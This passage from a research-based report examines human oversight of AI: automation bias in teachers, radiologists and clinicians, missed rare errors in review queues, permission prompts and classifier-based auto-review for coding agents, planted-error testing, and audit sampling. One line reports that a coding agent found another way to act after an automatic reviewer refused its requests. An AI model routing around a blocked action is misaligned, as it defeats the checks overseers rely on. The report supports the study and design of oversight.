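None of these experiments shows whether people defer to AI in particular, because they might also follow a colleague's bad advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh for work that deserved 8 or too lenient for work that deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

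When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. The harsh suggestions were three points off, so teachers corrected much of the error under either label. After adjustment for teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the remaining error by a modest 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

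A checklist told the teachers which of the five parts of the exercise were correct, so they did not have to find the mistake. The experiment measured their willingness to overrule a mark they could see was wrong. On real essays, where the fair mark is uncertain, they might defer more or rely more on their own reading.

It is less clear why harshness mattered. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The paper's statistical analysis also points to perceived ability, but teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. They gave these ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. Younger teachers and those confident with technology showed the clearest deference, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to say who makes a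 better reviewer.

### Experts who made too little use of good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest diseases. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. Seeing the clinical history improved their average accuracy, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

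The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but too little overall, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The AI's advice improved their estimates when it was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Accuracy was judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the standard itself could be wrong.

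Fact-checkers also underused advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants judged whether statements were true. They sometimes saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often it was right. If the adjusted estimate gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, anyone who follows it will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than if they had followed it, and they put in less effort.

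The participants looked less carefully and still did not follow the AI. Their main mistake was to overrate their own impressions, which they could do however briefly they had looked. The drop in effort made those impressions only slightly less accurate.

The two studies reach different conclusions about the cause. In the fact-checking experiment, people trusted the AI about as much as they should have but trusted themselves too much, while earlier work on the radiologists attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI. A hospital would need to know the cause to correct the problem, since showing radiologists the AI's track record won't help if they already believe it but overrate their own accuracy.

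### How one reviewer makes both mistakes

A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will often follow some of each. For example, a pathologist who always moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate moves too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong.

Treating shared evidence as independent causes a less obvious problem. A radiologist can combine two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds of disease by the strength of each, where strength means how many times likelier the evidence is in a patient with the disease than in one without it:

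final odds = initial odds × strength of own evidence × strength of AI's evidence

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the initial odds are 1 to 9, and the radiologist treats anyone whose chance of having it is above 50%. The radiologist gives the AI half the correct weight, which in this formula means using the square root of the AI's strength.

In one patient, the radiologist notices a faint shadow whose strength as evidence is 6, which raises the chance of pneumonia to 40%. The AI also flags pneumonia with a strength of 6, but only because of the same shadow, so the chance is still 40%. The radiologist counts the flag as new evidence, multiplies the odds by another 2.4 (the square root of 6), gets a 62% chance and treats the patient.

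In another patient, the radiologist sees a fairly clear image, with a strength of 0.5. The AI has picked up a pattern that the radiologist can't see, which provides independent evidence with a strength of 20. The correct chance is 53%, but the radiologist estimates 20% and sends the patient home.

The same radiologist, using the same rule, has overtrusted the AI once and undertrusted it once. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that an AI's advice can be harmful on average if the reviewer counts shared evidence twice, but not if the reviewer's only mistake is giving the AI too little weight. Shared evidence can also be counted twice when neither finds anything. If the radiologist and the AI both overlook the area behind the heart, the lack of a finding from the AI will seem to confirm that the image is clear.

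A good remedy therefore has to help reviewers tell when the AI is right. Changing only how much they trust it overall reduces one kind of mistake, accepting its wrong answers or rejecting its right ones, but increases the other.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as some projects require for AI-suggested labels. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. People who saw its answer first, including physicians, were more likely to defer to it. Recording a judgement first also lets the reviewer compare it with the AI's answer, and lets the hospital measure harmful switches and missed corrections.

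*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no such advantage in overall accuracy. It tested 70 clinicians on written cases, using a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap that size. On final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

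These results are compatible with Xu's. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so clinicians who deferred to it usually gained. Judging first protects against wrong advice, so a trial in which most advice is right will mainly show the drawback of judging first. The protection is also only partial. Physicians in the CORA study answered first and still abandoned 35% of their correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed.

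Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's diagnoses matched the clinician's more often when the clinician went first. Their system was supposed to analyse the case independently, but it received the clinician's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore also has to keep the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

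### Warnings and accuracy ratings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light, which people can do well without help. They classified 60 images, usually with suggestions from an AI that made the same kind of mistake each time, and then 25 images alone.

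Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those told that it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked without it. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced these repeated mistakes. In the third experiment, however, people who read the warning and then used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

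A warning could lower accuracy when the AI is usually right. If a warning had made the physicians in the CORA study 15 percentage points less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, they would have avoided about 7 harmful switches but lost about 26 corrections.

Case-by-case ratings avoid this problem if they are accurate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such system. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

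The rating was the average judgement of three other AI models, so the physicians may have done better because they had a second source of advice, not because they thought more critically. Other models can probably spot errors inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, which they may also make. If they made the same error, a green light would make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

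Experience alone may not teach reviewers when to doubt an AI. Digital Health Insights reports experiments by Viñas in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of how well patients would respond to a treatment. The doctors did not notice it was wrong, even when patients recovered equally often without the treatment.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations often lead people to follow more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, even though they should help reviewers find the flaws in wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The improvement came from participants following more of the correct advice. They overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%).

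*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off when explanations included examples of similar cases. With these examples, people followed correct advice more often than with explanations that only listed the important features, but they rejected wrong advice less often than with no explanation. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite the bad explanations, probably because physicians could check the explanations against what they already knew.

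Citations had a similar effect on the physicians in the CORA study. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% otherwise. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have called a citation supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Randomly assigning good and bad citations would show how much the citations themselves matter.

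Citations do help indicate whether an answer is right. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most reviewers found a citation supportive, and on 66% when they did not. Citations are most useful to a reviewer who has the time and knowledge to read the source and judge whether it applies to the patient.

### Accountability

Managers often try to prevent deference by making the reviewer responsible for the final decision, but there is less evidence for this than for the other remedies. Goulas and colleagues found that how much responsibility teachers attributed to the AI grader correlated with how far they let its harsh marks stand. This suggests that reviewers should know the decision is theirs, but the researchers did not test whether telling them so has any effect.

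Participants in the fact-checking experiment were offered money for accuracy, a mild form of accountability, but they still underused the AI. Raising the stakes won't stop people from sincerely overrating their own judgement.

Accountability can also increase deference to the AI if reviewers have to justify only their disagreements. Participants in the greenhouse gas experiment rejected fewer suggestions when they had to do extra typing to reject one. A hospital gives radiologists the same incentive if it makes them justify every change to an AI draft but lets them sign an unchanged draft without explanation. It could instead ask for a reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI.

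### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If reviewers are bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's, it may be better to rely on one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology results to work out who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists had combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement correctly, so better training could change this result.

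An invented example shows why splitting the work between an AI and people can be better. Both check the same 1,000 statements. The AI is confident about 600 and gets 97% of those right, while people who see its answer get 92% right. On the other 400, the AI gets 65% right and people get 75% right.

| Who decides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI on everything | 842 |
| People with AI help on everything | 852 |
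| AI on the 600, people on the 400 | 882 |

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested five ways for people and an AI to judge statements together, using real participants. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the remaining statements along with its prediction. Hiding the prediction on those statements made almost no difference, because a prediction carries little information when the AI is uncertain. When a person had to make every decision, showing the AI's prediction was clearly better than hiding it, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

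The case for splitting the work between people and the AI depends on how good the AI is. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best split would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Splitting the work also means that people don't review the cases in which the AI is confident, and its confidence may become unreliable when the patients or statements change. A developer should therefore send a random sample of the automated cases to reviewers who have not seen the AI's answer. If the AI is right on 97% of 600 cases, a sample of 100 will contain about three mistakes. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a sharp fall in accuracy but not a small one.

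## Reviewing a system in use: rare errors, alerts and approval requests

A company whose chatbot holds a million conversations a day can't have people read them all, so a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, scans every conversation and flags the suspicious ones. Each flagged conversation waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it and decides whether it is harmful. If it is, someone still has to act, for instance by closing an account or changing the model's instructions.

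A harmful conversation can be missed at any of these steps. The classifier may never flag it, reviewers may not reach it in the queue, or a reviewer may read it and let it pass. Even if the reviewer makes the right decision, the correction may come too late to help anyone.

### A million conversations a day

Suppose 100 of the million conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, or 10,089 in total. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations is harmful, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all conversations. If each reviewer checks 200 flags a day, the company needs about 50 reviewers to check them all in a day.

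Now suppose it has only 40 reviewers, who open 8,000 flags a day, or 79% of the queue, in random order. They recognise 70% of the harmful conversations they read.

| What happens to the 100 harmful conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| The classifier never flags them | 10 |
| The classifier flags them but no reviewer reaches them | 19 |
| A reviewer reads them and lets them pass | 21 |
| A reviewer catches them | 50 |

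The company's records would list the 50 that reviewers caught and give no sign of the other 50.

A more sensitive classifier would help very little here. If it flagged 95 of the harmful conversations instead of 90, reviewers would catch about three more. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would shrink the queue to about 5,090 flags. Clearing that queue would take 26 reviewers, so the company's 40 reviewers would reach every flag and catch 63 harmful conversations.

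Reviewers can also start with the flags that the classifier scores as most suspicious. This works well if the scores are good, but reviewers may never reach the subtle cases ranked near the bottom. With 2,089 unread flags a day, the backlog would pass 60,000 within a month.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

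Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on radiologists doing their normal work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening, under invented names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

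Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists in the second session knew they were in an experiment and had none of the interruptions of a working day. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A test that varied only rarity would be almost impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer.

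In the clinic, the radiologists also raised fewer false alarms, on 20% of healthy mammograms compared with 27%, although this difference could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that they needed more evidence before flagging a case. In signal detection terms, their criterion rose from about −0.28 to 0.16. Their discrimination, d′, also fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, but with only 50 cancers, that could easily be due to chance.

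A meta-analysis also points to the criterion as the source of the effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that journals publish striking results more readily. The researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

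The distinction also explains an apparent failure to replicate the effect. Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which rarity did not change radiologists' overall accuracy score. That score measures discrimination and is unaffected by the criterion. Gur's team reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with rarity, as expected if their criterion had changed.

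Reluctance to flag rare things is usually sensible, since an ambiguous shadow on a scan is probably harmless when almost every patient is healthy. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The reviewers in the chatbot example are in a similar position to the radiologists in the clinic, because only 0.9% of the flags they review are real. The example's assumed 70% detection rate comes from the radiology experiment. Reducing false alarms could therefore help the reviewers by both shortening the queue and making real cases less rare within it. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, about 8% of flags would be real.

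People may be worst at finding the rarest kinds of error. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had little practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Reviewers also have little practice with rare errors, so one who reliably catches common scams may still overlook an unusual one.

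Telling people immediately whether each answer was right seems to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave this feedback, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

The effect is less certain to carry over to reading conversations, because these experiments used images. The opposite can happen when people sort items into a loosely defined category without feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people widened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees real harassment might start to flag rudeness as harassment. A company would see this as a rising false alarm rate on conversations it knows to be harmless.

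### Attention over a long shift

Older studies tested vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that these studies also suggest people are more likely to miss an item when it is rare, but that their participants watched for signals that soon disappeared. A radiologist, by contrast, can look at an image for as long as necessary. The older findings therefore apply more directly to someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past than to someone working through a queue.

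A reviewer with unlimited time can still stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. A lapse lowers detection without adding false alarms, so error rates alone may not distinguish it from a reluctance to flag. Shorter shifts might reduce lapses, but a reluctant reviewer may need clearer instructions about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

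### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Coding agents can run commands that delete files or send data elsewhere, so many of them ask the user for permission first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex could take most of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, but 720 would have required a person's approval.

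Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of them.

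In a more informative test, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have detected about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

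The testers had no code of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic published the comparison to support making auto mode the default, and didn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier wrongly blocked. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that a person who clicks "approve" all day is a weak safeguard.

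Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The drop could be due to fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Many users avoid approval requests by writing rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such rules, and most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start a program that does almost anything. These rules reduce coverage because no person reviews a dangerous command that matches one.

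Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users also supervise differently. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that experienced users stay involved, but they don't measure whether those users would notice a dangerous command.

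People seem to think harder about an agent's plan than about its individual commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of permission requests. They probably rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. But a plan is short, arrives once and concerns something the user cares about, unlike the two-hundredth request to run a command.

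### How developers say they oversee agents

Interviews with developers also point to the importance of planning. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before the work starts, such as a list of things the agent may never delete
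- agreeing on a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result afterwards

They rarely watched the agent at work. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they preferred to wait for the result. When the agent went wrong partway through, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

Reviewing the result was hard too. The developers had not written the code, so they understood it less well, and there was a lot of it. Each time they asked for a fix, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line, but many relied on four shortcuts:

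- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces, but some are much riskier than others. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects stop checking its work where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can miss the same kinds of mistakes, as two human reviewers can.

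These are developers' own accounts, mostly from one company. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which make the final review harder and give an agent more time to depart from its plan, so the developers' habits may work less well today.

Requiring people to stop and check doesn't ensure that they do. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with a tool for reviewing scientific literature. The tool would not continue until the user had confirmed each stage, yet 35% of participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show how many errors these people would have missed.

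Developers of agents have responded by sending people fewer requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The mode's classifier returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's example, an automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and the other three reached a person. People may examine three requests more carefully than 720, but neither company reports how well people judge the remaining requests. Both companies warn that their automatic reviewers make mistakes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

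### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers by planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 70% of real ones too. If they find 35 real errors in the same period, the estimated total is

35 / 0.70 = 50

so they probably missed about 15. The estimate is rough. With 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which would put the total between about 44 and 57, and chance in how many real errors the reviewers happened to find widens that range further.

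The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the planted errors are easier to find and reviewers caught only half of the real ones, there were 70 real errors and reviewers missed 35. Real errors that someone discovered later, perhaps through a complaint, make better test items than invented ones. For example, some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues planted came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal.

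Reviewers also must not recognise the test items, and the items must not cause harm. Evans and colleagues gave each test mammogram a fictitious patient and kept it out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. The researchers suggest that hospitals could do this routinely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that airports already use, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a fake gun or bomb to the image of a real bag and immediately notifies screeners who spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

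Planted errors may also help people find real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the targets without extra help and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra targets and pointed them out after each answer. The extra targets probably helped by making targets seem more common. The result supports an earlier finding by Wolfe and colleagues that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improve the detection of rare ones.

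The benefit did not extend to kinds of target the researchers never planted. When every extra target was a T, students got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the most common extra target. A company that plants only fraud cases may therefore improve its reviewers' detection of fraud but learn nothing about how well they detect threats of violence.

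Other studies suggest that planting errors will improve detection only modestly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of seven remedies tried in Wolfe's experiments, only bursts of frequent targets worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students hardly ever raised a false alarm. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Measurement is therefore a stronger reason to plant errors than any improvement in detection.

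Planting errors in the review queue tests only the reviewers. If a company instead inserts test conversations before the classifier, it can count how many the classifier fails to flag, how many the reviewers never get to, and how many they read and let pass.

Random checks are a poor way to find the classifier's misses when harm is this rare. In the chatbot example, ten of the unflagged conversations are harmful, or about one in 99,000. A reviewer who read 200 random unflagged conversations a day would need more than a year, on average, to find a harmful one. User complaints and conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold are better places to look.

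### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

A company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, if two reviewers check the same items independently. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is

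40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so both missed about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose there are another 30 errors that neither reviewer knows how to recognise. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 90. A milder version of this problem occurs whenever some errors are harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one looks mainly for fraud and the other for threats, their lists will overlap very little even if they miss almost nothing between them.

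Planted errors can reveal a kind of mistake that both reviewers miss, but only if someone thinks to plant that kind. It therefore makes sense to plant errors and also use a second reviewer with different training.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The EU changed the timetable for its high-risk rules in 2026, so older guides may give the wrong start date for these duties.

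In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question whether it should only require awareness of automation bias rather than regulate the risk directly. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians with AI training did worse in the Pakistani trial when given flawed recommendations.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where managers decide how many cases each person reviews and how much time they get. For example, a provider could include a clear warning about the bias, and a hospital could still give the system to an overworked radiologist. Laux and Ruschemeier want both parties to be accountable and propose that the technical standards accompanying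 the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

Enforcement is also difficult, because to show that a reviewer deferred too much to a system, a regulator has to know the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Planted errors would partly solve this, because whoever plants them knows the answer. A regulator could ask a hospital what share of fractures deliberately left out of the AI's draft its radiologists catch, which would be much better evidence than a training certificate. Such tests would be harder to build for asylum or school admissions, where experts may disagree about the right outcome. Even there, a deployer could plant factual mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth or another applicant's exam results, and count how many its reviewers notice.

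## Audits: samples, access and independence

An audit is a check by someone outside the process, against a stated standard. A regulator audits a hospital's radiology reports when it re-reads a sample of signed reports to see whether the error rate stays below a required level. A radiologist who corrects a draft report is not auditing, because that correction is part of the process. How much an audit reveals depends largely on what the organisation lets the auditor see and on whether the auditor can report bad news without suffering for it.

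### From scope to consequence

New York City's Local Law 144 is a convenient example because it prescribes most of an audit's steps. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year.

An auditor first needs a scope, meaning the systems and risks to examine. Local Law 144 covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" an employer's judgement, and auditors have to look for bias only by race and sex, not by age or disability. The auditor then needs access, but Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that auditors typically can't examine the vendor's software or training data directly. They take a sample, normally of past applications, and apply a prescribed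 calculation to it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A lower ratio would break the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot possible discrimination.

The employer must then post a summary of the results on its website. The city can fine employers for skipping the audit, the posting or a required notice to applicants, but not for a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

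An audit with a narrow scope can be correct but still mislead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI companies and describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product while a customised version for one client has weaker safeguards. Or the company may change a filter a week after the audit, so the report describes a system no longer in use. They therefore want audit results to lapse automatically when a system changes materially. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more auditing, but audits can become outdated in the same way at any hospital that updates its software every month.

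### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs are failures, by whatever standard the audit uses. The chance that n random outputs contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a system's outputs are failures, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. An auditor who checks 300 random outputs and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a random sample of n outputs with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3/n.

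| Random outputs checked, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, an auditor must check about 30,000. At six minutes each, this would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

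An auditor who draws 300 outputs at random learns nearly as much about a set of ten million as about a set of 10,000. If the company picks the 300, or they all come from one hospital, finding no errors in them is weak evidence about the rest.

The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to the average across all requests. If speakers of a dialect wrote 15 of 300 requests, finding no failures among those 15 shows only that the failure rate for that dialect is probably below 18%. An auditor concerned about a small group has to review more of its requests than a random sample would include.

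Requiring zero failures in a small sample is a crude test. A system that fails on 0.5% of outputs would pass a test of 300 outputs about 22% of the time, while a system that fails on only 0.1% would fail the test about 26% of the time. If the test used 3,000 outputs and allowed up to six failures, the worse system would pass less than 1% of the time and the better one about 97%.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a failure rate of 2% looks like 1%, so a clean sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. In general, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(nd), where n is the sample size and d is the proportion of failures the auditor recognises.

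### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Auditors also raise false alarms. If someone has measured how often the auditor makes each kind of mistake, the correction used earlier for an AI grader's verdicts works here too. Its general form is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Suppose an auditor re-reads 1,000 signed radiology reports and judges 70 of them wrong, an observed rate of 7%. The auditor catches 60% of wrong reports and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones, so the specificity is 96%. The true rate is then

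(0.07 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.56 ≈ 5.4%

About 32 of the 70 flags are real errors and 38 are false alarms. The auditor also missed about 21 errors.

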